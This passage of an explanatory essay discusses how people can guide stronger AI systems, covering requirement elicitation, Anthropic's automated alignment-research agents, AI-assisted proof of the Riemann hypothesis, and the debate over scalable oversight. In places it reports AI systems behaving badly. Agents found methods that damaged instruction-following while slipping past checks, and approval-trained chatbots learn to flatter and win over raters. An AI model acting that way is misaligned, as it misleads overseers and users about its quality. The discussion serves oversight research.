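2. The model divides the project into a tree of smaller decisions.
3. For each decision, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
4. It summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them.
5. After the last decision, it writes a full requirements document for the website.

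A user can pick out one of about a trillion possible websites (4²⁰) by answering twenty questions with four options each, without having to write or read a specification.

To test the method, the researchers wrote requirements for 37 websites, based on real ones, and treated these requirements as what the user wanted. An AI model played a non-expert user with them in mind. The score is the share of these requirements that ended up in the document.

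| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure is a 54% improvement for Gemini when small choices replace free conversation. Compared with asking nothing, small choices improved Gemini's performance by 19% and Claude's by under 4%. Free conversation made two of the three models worse than asking nothing, so the form of the questions evidently matters.

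Zhou and colleagues also tried the method with human users, but these scores come from simulated ones. The simulated user had a complete description of the site it wanted, whereas someone starting a recipe website may not have thought about half the decisions. The experiment is good evidence that small choices can reveal what users already want, but weaker evidence about people who find out what they want by seeing a first version and disliking it.

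Here the model learns mostly about one customer and one project. The researchers also used the users' answers as a reward for training the model to ask better questions, and this learning could carry over to the next customer.

### What AI research agents gained from people

Users know what they want from a website, and experienced researchers might be expected to know which ideas are worth trying. Two studies of AI research agents at Anthropic provide evidence on whether they do.

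In the first study, from April 2026, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents working on weak-to-strong training. They gave each agent in one team a different starting direction and let the other team choose its own. The directions were deliberately vague, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. The directed team improved faster and reached a higher final score. The undirected agents soon settled on similar ideas, such as training the student on its own answers, though they still reached almost three times the PGR of the human-tuned methods.

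To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the agents working on family $i$. The entropy is about 3.2 bits if nine agents each work on a different family, and zero if all nine work on the same one. The entropy stayed higher in the directed team.

The directions seem to have helped because they differed from one another. They probably contained little expertise, and nine vague suggestions from a textbook's table of contents might have worked as well. But in development runs, a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance led to much worse results. Those ideas clustered around a few themes, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. The agents needed variety early on and the freedom to drop a failing idea.

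More detailed instructions made agents perform worse. In other development runs, the researchers prescribed a workflow in which an agent proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a quick test and then trained in full. Agents without a workflow did better because they could test a doubtful assumption quickly before committing to a long experiment. These comparisons were informal. The main one had only one team on each side, and because agents in a team shared their findings, it amounts to comparing one run with another.

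The second study tested human expertise under more favourable conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had each published on at least one of the ten behaviours and had up to eight hours per idea. Thirty agent runs each started from one of these ideas, with instructions to implement it faithfully before trying anything else, and another 30 chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help either.

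One reason may be that the human ideas contained little that the agents lacked. The first of the four steps in learning from a weaker party requires that party to have something the stronger one lacks, and here people and agents had read the same literature. An AI judge that rated some of the methods for novelty gave the human ideas on sycophancy 36 out of 100 and the agents' winning method 39. On power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42.

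Chen and colleagues say that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help, because both groups of agents began with a review of work written by people. When they removed this review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the safety gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was also a single run, but it suggests that the agents learned more from what researchers had published than from what a researcher told them directly.

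The agents' best methods also beat the human ideas themselves on all seven problems for which people had proposed any. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on average, compared with 20% for the six human proposals. The comparison favors the agents, because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the human researchers could not revise theirs after seeing a result.

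People still decided what counted as success. Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks and checked each one by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. Their choice mattered because agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but this check had gaps. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and each fall was small enough to pass. Together, the falls look like real damage that the agents had no reason to avoid.

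### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematician's guidance may have mattered more in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the day after the announcement.

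Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, writes that Alpöge guided Claude extensively for months and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof without this guidance. He disputes the idea that Claude found the proof alone, which many people on social media seemed to believe.

Neither was clearly the weaker party. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician, and he may have been better than Claude at choosing an approach but worse at carrying it out. If so, this is another case in which the value of his input is less puzzling once we define the task narrowly enough.

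The case does show that a person can work productively with a system on a problem neither had solved, even when no person could read the finished proof line by line. This was possible because the proof checker, Lean, would reject an invalid proof whoever proposed it, so Alpöge could suggest a direction without being able to verify where it led.

To test Marcus's stronger claim, that Claude needed him, someone would have to give the same model the same computing time without a guide, or with a less gifted one, and nobody has done this. Cases like this also reach the public because they succeeded. Other mathematicians may have guided a model just as carefully for months in the wrong direction, and nobody would have written about them.

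### Whether people can guide much stronger systems

The proof assistant Lean can check a proof but not a plan for making an AI system safe. The disagreement about human guidance is mostly about questions like how to make an AI system safe, whose answers Lean can't check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation, and used to work at several AI companies. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by listing their disagreements and showing how large each one was. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align superintelligence. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

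The case for Irving's side starts from the fact that checking work can be easier than doing it. In 2018 he and two colleagues proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Suppose one system claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, and its opponent disputes this. The first system has to state a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of those totals must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They split it the same way, and after ten rounds a single number remains, which the judge can look up to settle the dispute. The same method applied to a long argument might let a person judge work they could never have produced.

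The method works only if the opponent can find the false half. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and neither system can tell which, the honest opponent can say only that the argument is unreliable. A judge who checks one step at random will find no error 99.9% of the time, so the argument will look almost the same as a sound one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving thinks most experiments on debate so far have been too weak to detect it, so their successes are limited evidence that it won't arise.

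Another argument for Yudkowsky's side is that AI systems tend to stay near human level only briefly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the example of Go, where AI programs went from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best within a year. If this happened more generally, people would have little time to learn which of their judgements about a system they could rely on. But Go has a clear winner, and progress may be slower where success is hard to measure.

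Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". At present, no one can definitely test whether a powerful system is safe. If Yudkowsky is right, AI will improve quickly at work that people can check and fall behind on work that depends on their unaided judgement.

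Irving is more worried about this than his raised hand suggests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which he wrote with Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that handing safety research to AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. This could happen because much of the research has no clear standard of success. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development had already passed. He also expects a significant change once models are better than the people supervising them, and existing experiments are not informative beyond that point.

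Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF and worked with Irving on debate, takes a position between the two. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

The experiments are inconclusive. The most encouraging recent result is that Claude Sonnet 5 improved a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data. The best had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the index Chen and colleagues used, and Sonnet 5 could see from the audit how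 well each attempt had worked. A person supervising a much stronger system would face a larger gap in ability and might have no audit they trusted.

Irving's optimism therefore rests mainly on theory that might work, and Yudkowsky's pessimism on a prediction that it won't be ready in time. The evidence from raters favours pessimism about the specific plan of continuing to collect quick approvals as models improve. In the 2024 experiments, people were already approving more wrong answers from models that were no better at the task, and a stronger model would not make those raters harder to fool.

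### What users and junior mentors have in common

People's input is more reliable when it is about themselves. A model may have far more information about cooking than the person who asks it for a pasta recipe, but it can't account for that person being vegan until they say so. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give this as an example of the comments they left out of their experiment, because they wanted only corrections that would apply to anyone asking the same question. A model classified just 47.9% of the comments in real conversations as meeting this standard, so their results leave out much of what users are best placed to teach.

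Junior mentors have the same advantage when they describe what it is like to work under the people they are mentoring. They lose it on subjects the senior could study just as well, such as the digital tools in the German workshop for teachers. The safety researchers whose ideas went to Anthropic's agents were in a similar position because, although they were experts, the agents had read the same papers on the subject.

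A senior leader with a mentor listens to one person, but RLHF usually combines many people's ratings in one reward model. Pooling works for facts because individual mistakes cancel out, but it can erase the knowledge that makes users worth asking, which is what each of them prefers. If 70% of people prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, a model that learns the most popular choice will give everyone short answers and disappoint 30% of them. Asking each person, as Zhou's method does, could satisfy nearly all of them.

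A model can also influence the people who give it feedback. A junior may hold back because the senior can damage their career, while most users can be blunt with a chatbot without fear. But the chatbot's training rewarded replies that people approved of, which gave it far more practice than any senior manager has had at finding replies that stop complaints. Reverse mentoring programmes try to protect juniors from retaliation, but users giving feedback to a model need protection from its ability to win their approval.

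People don't always know their own interests as well as they know their circumstances. Someone who gave the flattering GPT-4o a thumbs-up probably did enjoy the reply, but they were less able to judge whether six months of such replies would be good for them, and a rating given seconds after reading can't capture that. They also usually never find out what the model learned from their rating, whereas a mentor who meets a senior every month can see what the senior made of the last conversation and correct a misunderstanding.
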